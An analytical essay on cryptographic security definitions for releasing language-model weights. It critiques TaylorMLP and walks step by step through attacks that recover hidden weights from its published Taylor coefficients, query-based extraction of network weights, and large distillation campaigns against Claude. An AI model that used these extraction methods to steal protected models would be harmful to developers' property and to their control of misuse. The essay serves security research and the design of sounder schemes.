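The cost limit also weakens the reduction to weight recovery. Weight-recovery security covers every efficient attacker, but the reduction works only for one who can recover the weights and run the original model in less time than one slow run. Real attacks may take much longer than that. Yang and colleagues needed 318.6 seconds to recover TaylorMLP's hidden weights for Llama 2 7B, or nearly a thousand times as long as one slow token takes in Wang and colleagues' measurements. Even if one run means an answer of 1,000 tokens,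 the slow model needs 324 seconds, while the attack and a fast run together need about 350. (The measurements come from different models and machines, so the comparison is rough.)

Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the reduction that TaylorMLP fails the efficient-inference definition. This does not follow from the reduction, although the conclusion may well be right, since ignoring the higher-order terms is a direct attack.

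An attacker recovers the weights once and then uses them as often as he likes, so the game should cover many runs. Let R be the one-off cost of recovery, c the cost of a fast run and c′ the cost of a slow one. After k runs the attacker has spent R + kc, and an ordinary user has spent kc′. The attack pays for itself once

k > R / (c′ − c).

With the figures above, this is 318.6 / (0.324 − 0.031), or about 1,090 tokens, which is a page or two of text.

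A designer can also require the attacker to save a worthwhile amount of computation, rather than any amount. For his total computation to be at most 1/s of the ordinary user's, the attacker needs at least R / (c′/s − c) runs. He needs about 2,430 tokens to halve the computation and about 9,430 to cut it to a fifth. A revised game would give him k random inputs, require him to answer nearly all of them correctly, and limit his computation to 1/s of that used by k slow runs. The reduction then works for any recovery attack that fits within this larger budget.

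No slow release can be secure in this game for every k. If R is the compute needed to distill a fast copy and c the compute needed to run it, the same formula gives the number of runs at which distilling and running the copy starts to take less compute than running the slow release. The developer can promise security only for fewer runs than that, and should state the number.

### Indistinguishability is out of reach

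In line 6 of the indistinguishability game, the attacker receives both candidate models, the release and the public key. Run and Run′ are public algorithms, so he can choose an input x, compute

Run(W₀, x), Run(W₁, x) and Run′(pk, W′, x),

and name the candidate whose output is closer to the release's. If W₀ gives 12, W₁ gives 9 and the release gives 12, the developer released W₀.

This attack works because correctness guarantees that the release's output is within the threshold δ of the right candidate's output. If the two candidates' outputs on some input are more than 2δ apart, the wrong candidate's output must be more than δ from the release's, and the attacker is certain to win. (This argument requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, which KL divergence itself does not.) The attacker has both candidates, so he can look for such an input before he runs the release.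 To avoid the randomness in word choice, he can compare the probabilities that each model gives to the next word.

The attack fails if the candidates behave identically. The printed game would allow this, because line 4 requires only that their weights differ, and two shuffled copies of one model would qualify. But the challenger trains the candidates separately, and separate training runs produce different behaviour. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models of 14 million to 410 million parameters that differed only in their seed. The outputs of the smallest models were about as far apart at the end of training as at the start. The outputs of larger models became more similar again late in training, so the gap may be narrower in today's much larger models. But the attacker needs only one input on which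 the gap is wider than 2δ.

Text alone can reveal which model wrote it. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three one-billion-parameter models on the same data with different seeds, then trained a classifier to identify which one wrote a given passage. The classifier was right 46 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for guessing. An attacker who can see the model's output probabilities has far more information.

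The attack takes one slow run and two fast ones, about 0.39 seconds in total for a single token with the slowest version of TaylorMLP. If the time limit t is shorter than one slow run, the attacker cannot finish this attack, and a proof of security might be possible. However, that proof would not cover anyone who ran the model even once. A strict limit would also not make TaylorMLP secure, because TaylorMLP leaves the attention layers unchanged. The attacker can find the right candidate by comparing one attention weight in the release with the same weight in each candidate model.

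Under any realistic resource limit, therefore, no scheme that closely reproduces the original's outputs can meet this definition. Indistinguishability still implies security against weight recovery, but this does not help a designer, because no such scheme achieves indistinguishability.

Loosening correctness makes the problem worse. Suppose δ is so large that any two models trained on D count as giving the same output. The developer could then train a third model on D and publish it regardless of which candidate the coin picked. The release would be correct and perfectly indistinguishable, but every user would have an unprotected model about as good as the original.

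Cryptographers avoid a similar problem in the encryption game by requiring two messages of equal length, because a ciphertext usually reveals how long the message is. Released weights reveal what the model does, so the game should require two candidates that give the same output on every input. This is close to the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which means rewriting programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent ones was the source. The developer can win this game, at least in simple cases. For example, if the candidates differ only in the order of their hidden units, shuffling the units at random makes them perfectly indistinguishable. But the release still contains a fully working model, so this definition isn't enough for a developer who wants to sell the model.

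### No game covers fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues list preventing abuse and unwanted modification among the goals of weight release, but none of their three games tests for it. In each game the attacker returns weights, an answer or a guess at a coin flip, but never a retrained model. A scheme could hide the original weights perfectly and still, like the shuffled model, let anyone train away the model's refusals.

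A game for this promise would give the attacker W′, a set of harmful training examples and a budget. He would return a modified model and win if it reached a stated score on the harmful task while keeping a stated level of general ability. His advantage would be how much his success exceeded that of an attacker with the same budget and data but no access to the release. Choi's edit-forgery game, for schemes with a secret key, covers only particular kinds of edit. Schemes that require the owner's permission for each use need a different game, in which the attacker also sees answers the owner authorised.

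### A checklist for a sound definition

- Name the promise the definition covers, and write the attacker's abilities into the game. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) does this with four switches: whether the attacker can see the model, add to its training data, tamper with material it reads in use, or query it. In weight release he can always see the model. Yang and colleagues' games give him no way to add training data, although anyone can post text on the web for developers to collect.

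- Let the attacker see as many versions as the developer will really expose. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, write this number into their game for TEE schemes, along with the amount of labelled data the attacker may use.

- Fix the distances and thresholds before testing any attack, separately for weights and outputs. Compare the output threshold with the distance between two training runs on the same data.

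- Try the definition on schemes that protect nothing, such as shuffling the hidden units or publishing an equally good substitute. If one of them passes, the definition is too weak.

- Look for an attack that works on every correct scheme because it only runs the release and reads the output. If there is one, the goal is unattainable.

- Measure success against an attacker who has the same budget but no release. Zhou and colleagues compare the models their attack extracts with a black-box reference, which shows how much the exposed weights added.

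- State the smallest saving that counts as a break and the number of uses over which the attacker can spread a one-off cost. Put his costs and the ordinary user's in the same unit.

- Put the scheme's real figures into every premise of a reduction. If recovering the weights takes five minutes and a slow run takes a third of a second, a proof that requires the opposite does not apply.

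## How TaylorMLP's hidden weights were recovered

Wang and colleagues presented TaylorMLP in November 2024 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. Seven months later, Yang and colleagues posted an attack that recovers the hidden weights and runs on a desktop computer without a graphics card. The attack requires only some division and solving equations with one unknown each.

### The published coefficients

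TaylorMLP alters the second half of the MLP layer y = U · Act(Vx + b) + c. It publishes V and hides U, b and c. A user can therefore compute z = Vx, the hidden units' inputs before the biases are added, but cannot apply the activation function without b or produce the output without U.

The scheme replaces these two steps with a Taylor series, which approximates a smooth function near a chosen point by using the function's derivatives there. (The first derivative is the slope, the second is the rate at which the slope changes, and so on.) For one hidden unit with expansion point z₀, let s = z₀ + b. Then

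Act(z + b) ≈ Act(s) + Act′(s)(z − z₀) + Act″(s)/2! · (z − z₀)² + … + Act⁽ᴺ⁾(s)/N! · (z − z₀)ᴺ.

N is the order of the series. The developer multiplies each coefficient by the unit's outgoing weight u, an entry of U, and publishes the products

θₙ = u · Act⁽ⁿ⁾(s) / n!

for n from 0 to N. The constant c goes into the order-zero coefficients. To run the layer, the user computes z − z₀, raises it to each power, multiplies by the θs and adds everything up. Neither u nor b appears in the release on its own.

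For example, suppose u = 0.8, b = 0.2, c = 0 and z₀ = 0.3, so that s = 0.5. The activation function is GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. The developer publishes θ₀ = 0.2766, θ₁ = 0.6940, θ₂ = 0.2464 and θ₃ = −0.0880. If a prompt makes z equal 0.8, the original unit contributes 0.8 × GELU(1) = 0.673 to the output. The published version gives 0.2766 + 0.6940 × 0.5 + 0.2464 × 0.25 − 0.0880 × 0.125 = 0.674.

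A Taylor series becomes less accurate farther from its expansion point. Wang and colleagues therefore ran text from the Pile, a large public dataset, through the model, recorded the smallest and largest z for each hidden unit, and put z₀ halfway between them. The user needs z₀ to do the subtraction, so it has to be public, and the scheme has no secret key.

As N grows, the series converges to the original output for every input with GELU, but not with SiLU, the function x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) used in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Wang and colleagues say that it always converges. SiLU's series converges only while z is within √(s² + π²) of z₀, and beyond that distance adding terms eventually makes the answer worse. In practice, Wang and colleagues protected only the units whose z varied least, and as many of them as they could without losing accuracy. They protected 10,000 of the 14,336 units in each layer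 of Llama-3-8B, 8,000 of 14,336 in Mistral-7B and 2,560 of 10,240 in Phi-2. They released the other units' outgoing weights unchanged.

### The deliberate slowdown

Each extra order adds a matrix of coefficients as large as the protected part of U, and the user has to multiply by it for every token. At order 8 the release contains nine numbers for each hidden weight. These are the figures for Llama-3-8B:

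| Version | Seconds per token | Slowdown | Average score on four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.031 | – | 0.440 |
| Order 0 | 0.036 | 1.16× | 0.207 |
| Order 2 | 0.068 | 2.19× | 0.434 |
| Order 4 | 0.134 | 4.32× | 0.440 |
| Order 6 | 0.228 | 7.35× | 0.441 |
| Order 8 | 0.324 | 10.45× | 0.441 |

At order 8, Mistral-7B ran 8.73 times slower than the original and Phi-2 ran 3.87 times slower, again with almost no loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues imagined that a company would try the slow version on its private data, then apply to the developer for the fast original. This plan works only if nobody can compute the original from the slow version. Their only argument for calling the transformation "irreversible" is that the release does not contain the hidden weights.

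### Cancelling the weight

All the coefficients that come from one weight contain that weight as a factor, so dividing one by another removes it. Yang and colleagues build their attack on this. For orders one and two,

θ₁ / (2θ₂) = u · Act′(s) / (u · Act″(s)) = Act′(s) / Act″(s).

The attacker can get the left side from the release. The right side depends only on s, so he can solve for s numerically, using a method such as Newton's. He can then calculate b = s − z₀ and u = θ₁ / Act′(s).

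Other pairs of orders work the same way. Yang and colleagues also allow order zero, but θ₀ includes c, so the weight cancels exactly at that order only if c is zero. If it isn't, the attacker can first find u and s from the higher orders, then get c by subtraction.

Two published numbers can be consistent with more than one s. GELU's first three derivatives are

- Φ(x) + xφ(x)
- φ(x)(2 − x²)
- φ(x)(x³ − 4x)

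where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the area under it to the left of x. In the example, the attacker sees 0.6940 and 0.2464 and computes 0.6940 / 0.4928 ≈ 1.408. The ratio of the first derivative to the second takes this value at x = 0.5 and again near x = −1.69.

The third coefficient rules out s = −1.69, which would require a weight of about −5.99 and make θ₃ = −0.183. The released value is −0.088, which fits s = 0.5. The attacker concludes that b = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and u = 0.6940 / 0.8675 = 0.8, as in the original. The extra orders that slow the model down also give him more equations to check his answer against.

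### Leaks that need no equation-solving

The release also reveals most of U without any work on s. A hidden unit has one outgoing weight for each entry of the layer's output, and all of these weights share the same s. Suppose that the unit in the example has a second outgoing weight of −0.4:

| Order | Derivative at s = 0.5 | Coefficient for weight 0.8 | Coefficient for weight −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
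| 1 | 0.8675 | 0.6940 | −0.3470 |
| 2 | 0.6161 | 0.2464 | −0.1232 |
| 3 | −0.6601 | −0.0880 | 0.0440 |

In every line, the last column is −0.5 times the one before it, which is also the ratio of −0.4 to 0.8. Any single order from one upwards therefore gives the ratios between the rows of U. In Llama 2 7B, each hidden unit has 4,096 outgoing weights, and an attacker who knows their ratios lacks only one scale factor per unit. Across the whole model, this reduces the unknowns from 1.44 billion weights to 352,256 scale factors.

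The coefficients hide the length of each column of U, but the column still points in its original direction or exactly the opposite one. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues exploited the same kind of leak in schemes that disguise weights on users' devices, where attackers can still identify the original weight vector from the direction of the disguised one.

In many models, the scale s isn't even hidden. The MLP layers of Llama 2, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B have no biases, so s is z₀, which the developer publishes. The attacker can compute u = θ₁ / Act′(z₀) with one division per weight. If the slope is close to zero at z₀, he can use a different order of the Taylor series. Two of the three models on which Wang and colleagues tested their scheme were therefore open to an attack that requires no root-finding.

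### How much the attack recovered

Yang and colleagues applied TaylorMLP to six models and then ran their attack on a machine with 20 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. They worked out the cost from Amazon's price of about $1.44 an hour for a comparable machine.

| Model | Protected weights | Recovered to within 1% | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 28 million | 99.99% | 20 s | $0.01 |
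| OPT-1.3B | 403 million | 99.76% | 117 s | $0.05 |
| OPT-2.7B | 839 million | 99.82% | 188 s | $0.07 |
| OPT-6.7B | 2.15 billion | 99.88% | 418 s | $0.17 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.44 billion | 100.00% | 319 s | $0.13 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.83 billion | 100.00% | 571 s | $0.22 |

The Llama 2 rows are better evidence than the OPT rows, because Meta trained the OPT models with ReLU. ReLU's second and higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so a Taylor series cannot approximate it and the attack has no ratio to solve. Yang and colleagues do not say how they dealt with this, but their analysis of rounding errors covers only SiLU and GELU, so they presumably replaced ReLU with one of those. Wang and colleagues tested none of the six models, but two that they did test, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, have the same kind of MLP layer as Llama 2, and the algebra does not depend on the model's size.

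The few failures come from rounding. Far from zero, the higher derivatives of SiLU and GELU are tiny, and a ratio of two tiny rounded numbers is unreliable. Yang and colleagues found that storing more digits helped but did not remove the problem. These failures give a developer little protection, though. When s is large and positive, the slope is almost 1 (for GELU at s = 4 it is 1.0005), so θ₁ is already a close copy of the weight. When s is very negative, all the coefficients are close to zero and the unit hardly affects the output.

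Every outgoing weight of a hidden unit gives another estimate of the same s, so instead of relying on one ratio, the attacker can average thousands of estimates or use the ones with the largest coefficients.

### When recovery pays for itself

For an attacker who only wants speed, recovering the weights saves time overall after about 1,090 tokens at order 8, by the rough estimate given earlier. At order 4, the slow model takes less extra time per token, so the threshold rises to 318.6 / (0.134 − 0.031), or about 3,090 tokens.

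These calculations treat a second on an ordinary processor as equal to a second on the Nvidia A100 graphics cards that Wang and colleagues used. Assuming such a card rents for $2 an hour, the slowdown at order 8 wastes about $0.00016 per token, so the $0.13 attack pays for itself after about 800 tokens. By either calculation, the attack breaks even within a few pages of text. It breaks even sooner for a model without biases, because the attacker can skip the root-finding.

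The break-even figures show that the slowdown is useless in practice. However, they do not support Yang and colleagues' claim that TaylorMLP also fails the efficient-inference definition. That definition limits the attacker to a single slow run, and recovery takes far longer than that.

The fixed ratios between rows supply a more direct argument. In the example, the second and third coefficients are 0.355 and −0.127 times the first, whichever outgoing weight one looks at. With d = z − z₀, a user can therefore compute

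p = d + 0.355d² − 0.127d³

once for the hidden unit, then multiply p by 0.6940 for one output and by −0.3470 for the other. The results are the same as those of the slow method, apart from rounding. The order-zero terms do not depend on the input in this kind of layer, so the user adds them up once and keeps the total.

For a whole layer at order 8, the attacker does one large matrix multiplication instead of the eight that the release prescribes. Computing p for each unit adds negligible work. The first token also requires adding up the order-zero terms, but even that token takes less arithmetic than in an ordinary slow run. Once the attacker has rearranged the sums, the model should run at close to its original speed. TaylorMLP therefore fails the efficient-inference definition, and the attacker doesn't need to recover any weights or know which activation function the model uses.

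### Why the original tests missed the flaw

Wang and colleagues tested their scheme against two kinds of attacker. Both attackers replaced the hidden weights with random numbers and tried to train them back to something useful.

In the fine-tuning experiment, he trained on the four datasets that Wang and colleagues used to score the models. Mistral-7B's average score fell from 0.461 to 0.078, and Phi-2's from 0.388 to 0.098. On MMLU, a test with four options per question, the two models scored 0.120 and 0.068, although guessing would score about 0.25. Scores so far below chance suggest that the models had stopped producing usable answers, so the results are weak evidence of what a competent attacker could achieve.

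In the distillation experiment on Llama-3-8B, the attacker trained the random weights to match the original model's outputs on 35,600 passages of web text. The resulting model had a perplexity of 256.62, compared with 12.72 for the original and 12.75 for TaylorMLP. In a sample answer, it kept repeating the meaningless word "addCriterion".

The training settings made this failure almost certain. One pass through the passages in batches of 64 gives about 556 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, started at 0.00001 and fell steadily to zero. Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW, which usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each update, so a weight could move only about 0.003 over the whole run. Developers typically start such models from random values of around 0.02. If Wang and colleagues did the same, most of the hidden weights ended up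 close to where they started.

A longer run would have been a fairer test of distillation but would still have missed the flaw, because neither attacker looked at the coefficients. If the developer had accidentally included the original weights in the download, both experiments would have given the same results. The experiments measured how hard it is to replace the hidden weights by training alone, but the claim was about what someone can compute from the release.

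When the protected model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the public model's weights are also a better starting point than random numbers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging*, tested TaylorMLP against attackers who filled the hidden layers with these public weights. The attackers wanted to merge the protected model with another one, combining the two sets of weights to get a model with both sets of skills. In one test, they merged a mathematics model with a general one. Built without the hidden weights, the merged model solved 55.25 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 62.17 per cent when the mathematics model had no protection.

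### The search for a repair

Wang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the attack or a corrected version of TaylorMLP. The closest thing to a repair is MergeBarrier, which Li and colleagues propose for preventing merging. It multiplies two of the attention matrices by a secret rotation that cancels out when the model runs, and replaces the MLP weights with the same kind of Taylor coefficients as TaylorMLP. Li and colleagues do not mention Yang and colleagues' attack, but they give two reasons why nobody should be able to invert the coefficients.

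If a TaylorMLP release includes orders one and two, the attacker has more equations than unknowns, contrary to one argument for its security. In Llama 2 13B, the base of all the models tested, a hidden unit has 5,120 outgoing weights. Even if it also had a bias, the attacker would have 10,240 coefficients from which to find 5,121 unknowns.

The other reason is that cutting the series short leaves an error, which Li and colleagues say turns recovery into learning with errors (LWE). LWE, which cryptographers use as a basis for real encryption, is the problem of finding secret numbers from many equations in modular arithmetic (where numbers wrap around, as on a clock), each with a small random error. But the error from cutting the series short arises when a user runs the model, because the shortened series differs slightly from the true activation function. The attack uses only the coefficients,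 which don't contain this error.

The TaylorMLP paper's security argument also runs in the wrong direction. A security proof has to show that anyone who could recover the weights could solve LWE. The paper instead says that recovering the weights "reduces to" solving LWE, which would mean that anyone who could solve LWE could recover the weights. It also says that LWE is NP-hard, but nobody has proved this for the versions that cryptographers use.

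According to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, ArrowCloak's designers had also argued that recovering their hidden transformation was an LWE problem, but this did not prevent the attack described earlier.

MergeBarrier did much better than TaylorMLP in Li and colleagues' own tests, but the Taylor coefficients contributed little on their own. Compared with merged models under the full scheme, merged models were on average 8.27 times as accurate with no protection, 7.19 times as accurate with only the coefficients, and 3.79 times as accurate with only the rotation. An attacker who used the ratio method to restore the MLP weights would still have to undo the rotation. He might be able to estimate it by finding the rotation that best turns the public base model's attention weights into the released ones. Li and colleagues do not report trying this attack.

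A developer could also change TaylorMLP to publish fewer orders. This would remove some of the attacker's equations, but at order one the model produces repetitive nonsense, and even a single order reveals the ratios between rows. Adding random noise to the coefficients would make each estimate of s less accurate, but the attacker can average over thousands of rows, so the noise would probably have to be large enough to harm the model's answers.

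Disguising the coefficients better might not protect U, because ThatE10's *Extracting Model Weights* recovers it without using them. The attacker feeds inputs through the published layer and records its outputs. He knows V, so if the layer has no biases, he can compute the value of every hidden unit for each input. The output is those values multiplied by U, which gives him a system of linear equations. He can solve it by least squares if he has at least as many independent inputs as there are hidden units, which for Llama-3-8B means a little over 14,000 tokens of text. In ThatE10's test on a Llama-style layer, the recovered weights differed from the originals by 0.0000017 on average.

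## What any runnable model gives away

ThatE10's attack on TaylorMLP needed only the inputs and outputs of one layer. Anyone who can run a released model can collect similar information about the whole model by choosing inputs and recording the outputs. A weight-release scheme cannot hide those outputs and still be correct. An attacker can use them to train an imitation and, for some small networks, to calculate the weights.

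### How many answers are enough

Cheng and colleagues prove two theorems about learning a model from its answers in OML, the design in which users need a permission token for each input. By Theorem 1, no such scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. If the model accepts only finitely many inputs, the attacker can request the answer to every input and store the answers in a table that replaces the model. Nobody could build this table for a language model, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. In the general case, the attacker collects answers to random inputs and picks the best-fitting model from a family of candidates that includes the original. The chosen model's expected error approaches zero as the answers accumulate.

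Theorem 3 gives a number of answers, N, that is enough:

N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Here ε is the average squared error the attacker will accept, with outputs on a scale from 0 to 1, and δ is the chance that his copy is worse than that. C is an unspecified constant from the proof. The pseudo-dimension d measures how flexible the family of candidates is. It is the largest number of inputs at which thresholds can be set so that every pattern of outputs above and below them is matched by some candidate. For straight lines d is 2, because lines can produce all four patterns for two thresholds but not all eight for three.

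A linear formula with nine inputs and a constant has d = 10. With C = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the bound is (10 + 4.6) / 0.0001, or about 146,000 answers. But an attacker can solve for the formula's ten unknowns exactly from the answers to ten well-chosen inputs. A developer who relied on the bound and allowed each customer 140,000 answers would not stop any customer from copying the formula.

The theorem gives a number of answers that is enough to copy the model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that an owner must keep N below a bound of the same form. This is necessary for security, but it doesn't guarantee that a smaller N is safe. The attacker in the theorem uses random inputs and knows only the family of candidates at the start. A real attacker can choose informative inputs, start from a public model, or copy only the skill he wants. The bound can be loose even for random inputs. Cheng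 and colleagues note that for yes-or-no classifiers, N grows roughly as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². With the same figures and all constants set to 1, that gives about 5,000 answers for d = 10.

The bound can also make a scheme look weaker than it is, because it counts answers but not computing time. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so if we record one bit of its output for each input, d is at most 128 and the bound is about 1.3 million answers. That many answers would almost certainly single out the key in principle, but nobody can search 2¹²⁸ keys to find it. The limit therefore matters to an owner only if attackers can do the fitting. That is much more realistic for trained networks than for ciphers, since the developer found the weights by fitting examples.

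The value of d for a large language model is unknown. If d equaled the number of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model, the bound would be 70 trillion answers with the same settings.

### A campaign of 13 million exchanges

Companies that distil commercial models use far fewer answers than that. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to copy abilities of its model Claude through the API. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by the Chinese developer MiniMax, which concentrated on programming and using software tools. Moonshot had 3.4 million exchanges and DeepSeek had 150,000. Together, the three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

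MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are less than a five-millionth of the 70 trillion answers above. An exchange usually contains many tokens, and the attacker can learn from each. But even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, the campaign falls short of the bound by a factor of more than 5,000. MiniMax wanted to improve its own model in a few areas, which takes much less data than reproducing all of Claude's behaviour from nothing.

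Anthropic attributed the campaign to MiniMax from request metadata and other technical evidence. It detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. These observations are good evidence that MiniMax found Claude's answers useful, but Anthropic did not measure how much they improved MiniMax's model. A joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) links such campaigns to much shorter development times and lower training costs. Later campaigns have been larger. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba.

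Anthropic could count these exchanges and close the accounts because the model ran behind its API, but a developer who has published a model can do neither. Releasing the model in a form that runs slowly makes distillation more expensive, but perhaps not enough to deter it. At TaylorMLP's slowest speed on Llama-3-8B, generating 13 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 1.2 million hours on one graphics card, or about $2.3 million at $2 an hour. At the original speed, they would cost about $220,000. Processing many prompts at once would reduce both figures.

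### Calculating weights from queries

A distilled copy imitates the original's answers but has different weights. For networks built from ReLU units, an attacker can sometimes use the answers to calculate the original weights as well. The toy model from the first section has one input and two hidden units. An attacker who knows this much, but none of the weights, could ask for six outputs:

| Input | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
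|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 14 |

A ReLU unit's output is zero on one side of some input value and rises in a straight line on the other. The model's graph therefore consists of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. The first pair of outputs gives a slope of 0, the second a slope of 6 and the third a slope of 2. A few more queries would confirm that no kink lies between the two inputs of a pair. The attacker extends the three lines until they meet and finds kinks at −0.5 and 1.

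The slope changes by +6 at the first kink and by −4 at the second. Each change equals the size of the unit's incoming weight times its outgoing weight. The graph is flat to the left of both kinks, so both units must be inactive there, since the slope would be −6 if only the first were active, 4 if only the second were, and −2 if both were. The first unit therefore has some positive incoming weight w, a bias of w/2 and an outgoing weight of 6/w. Setting w = 2 gives the original weights 2, 1 and 3, and w = 20 gives the published 20, 10 and 0.3. Both sets produce the same outputs, so no query can reveal which one the developer started with, but the attacker has recovered everything else.

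With many inputs, the attacker measures how the slope changes in each input direction as he crosses a kink. The changes are proportional to the unit's incoming weights, so their ratios give a row of V up to one unknown factor. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) calls this row, together with its bias, the unit's signature. The factor's sign matters because a negative factor keeps the ratios but swaps the sides of the kink on which the unit is silent and active. The attacker finds the signs in a separate step, uses the recovered layer to compute the next layer's inputs, and repeats the process. In deeper layers he has to combine several kinks for each unit, because at any one kink he can't measure the weights from units in the previous layer that are silent there.

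The idea that a network's outputs can determine its weights predates the practical attacks. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) cites a theorem by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, who showed that, under suitable assumptions, someone who knows the network's whole function exactly can reconstruct its parameters. But an attacker has only finitely many outputs, each with limited precision.

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues extracted a 100,000-parameter network that reads handwritten digits, using about 3 million queries in less than an hour. Their copy's output was never off by more than 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003. However, the time needed to find the signs of the weights grew exponentially with the number of hidden units. In 2023, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* presented a method that avoids this exponential growth and demonstrated it on an image classifier with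 eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

The signatures remained hard to extract from deep networks. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) presents the first complete extraction that runs in polynomial time. The method consistently recovered at least eight layers of networks trained on small images, whereas the paper reports that earlier attacks could barely extract the first three layers of networks of similar width.

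Some attacks need only the model's final label, such as "cat" or "dog". *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) recovers weights from the shape of the boundaries between labels. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions whether that attack really runs in polynomial time. This dispute matters more for APIs than for released models, whose users can normally read the full numerical output.

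None of these methods can extract a modern language model. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the polynomial-time attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and work only on fairly small or simple ReLU networks. Language models usually run with 16 bits or fewer, and many use smooth activation functions such as SiLU, which have no kinks. Partial results may not help the attacker either, because someone can recover many weight directions correctly and still not have a useful classifier (*Extraction meets Distillation*, 2026).

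Attackers can also extract part of a language model through its API. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final weight matrices of two OpenAI models this way for under $20. The final matrix turns a hidden vector of at most a few thousand numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so every list of scores lies in a space with only as many dimensions as the hidden vector. An attacker can find that space with linear algebra, which reveals the matrix up to an unknown change of coordinates but does not reveal the earlier layers.

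### Virtual black-box obfuscation

Someone who holds a released model can read its code as well as its answers. At best, a scheme could ensure that the code gives them no extra help, which cryptographers call virtual black-box obfuscation. An obfuscator rewrites a program without changing what it does. It meets this definition if, for every efficient attacker that reads the rewritten program and answers a yes-or-no question about it, some efficient simulator that can only query the program answers "yes" with almost exactly the same probability. A model released this way would expose no more than an API with no limit on use, though users could still distil it.

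Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof uses two programs that share two random secrets, α and β, each n bits long:

- C returns β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise.
- D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

An attacker who has the obfuscated versions of both programs can run D on the code of C. The result is 1 however well the obfuscator has scrambled them, because both still work. If the developer replaces C with a program Z that always returns 0, the result is 0, so the attacker can tell C from Z every time.

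The simulator can only send queries. C and Z return the same outputs unless the simulator happens to query α, and D returns 0 on any program the simulator submits unless that program returns β on α. With 128-bit secrets, even a trillion queries give the simulator a chance of well under one in 10²⁶ of hitting either exception. It therefore outputs "yes" almost equally often in the two cases, while the attacker outputs "yes" in one and "no" in the other, so no simulator can match the attacker in both.

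Barak and colleagues combine the pair into one program by adding an input bit that selects C or D. But a logic circuit accepts inputs of a fixed length, and an obfuscated circuit may be too long to serve as its own input. They therefore have the program also supply α in encrypted form and carry out single logic steps on encrypted bits. The attacker can then run C on the encrypted α one step at a time, without feeding in the whole circuit.

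The theorem rules out an obfuscation method that works for all neural networks. The programs in the proof are contrived, and the theorem does not imply that any particular language model is impossible to obfuscate. Barak and colleagues extend the result to shallow circuits of threshold gates, which are in effect neural networks with on-off units, assuming that certain large numbers are hard to factor.

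The impossibility result does not apply to some classes of function, such as password checks, which accept a single secret string and reject everything else. Under suitable hardness assumptions, a developer can publish a password check as a specially designed hash (a scrambled value that is hard to reverse), and an attacker who has the code can do no better than guess passwords. This works because a password check gives the same answer to almost every query, whereas a useful language model gives informative answers to nearly all of them.

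Functions that anyone can learn exactly from queries can also meet the virtual black-box definition, but for a less helpful reason, which is that queries already reveal everything the developer would publish. In the toy model, a developer could divide each unit's incoming weight and bias by the size of the incoming weight, multiply its outgoing weight by the same amount, and list the units in order of bias. The original weights and the published ones both give the same standard form, with units (1, −1, −4) and (1, 0.5, 6). A simulator can work out this form from queries, so publishing it satisfies the definition for networks like this one.

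### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). The obfuscated program must compute exactly the same function as the original and be at most polynomially slower or larger. If two programs of equal size compute the same function, an efficient attacker must have at most a negligible advantage in guessing which one was obfuscated.

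Their impossibility proof does not apply to iO, because C and Z compute different functions. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021) shows how to build iO for general circuits from four hardness assumptions. Cheng and colleagues rely on iO in their Theorem 2, on permission tokens, but present it as a theoretical anchor rather than a practical method.

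The weight-indistinguishability game becomes essentially iO if the two candidate models must give identical outputs on every input, as suggested earlier, and must also have the same shape. The definition must cover every such pair, not just those produced by training, because two separate training runs would almost never produce one.

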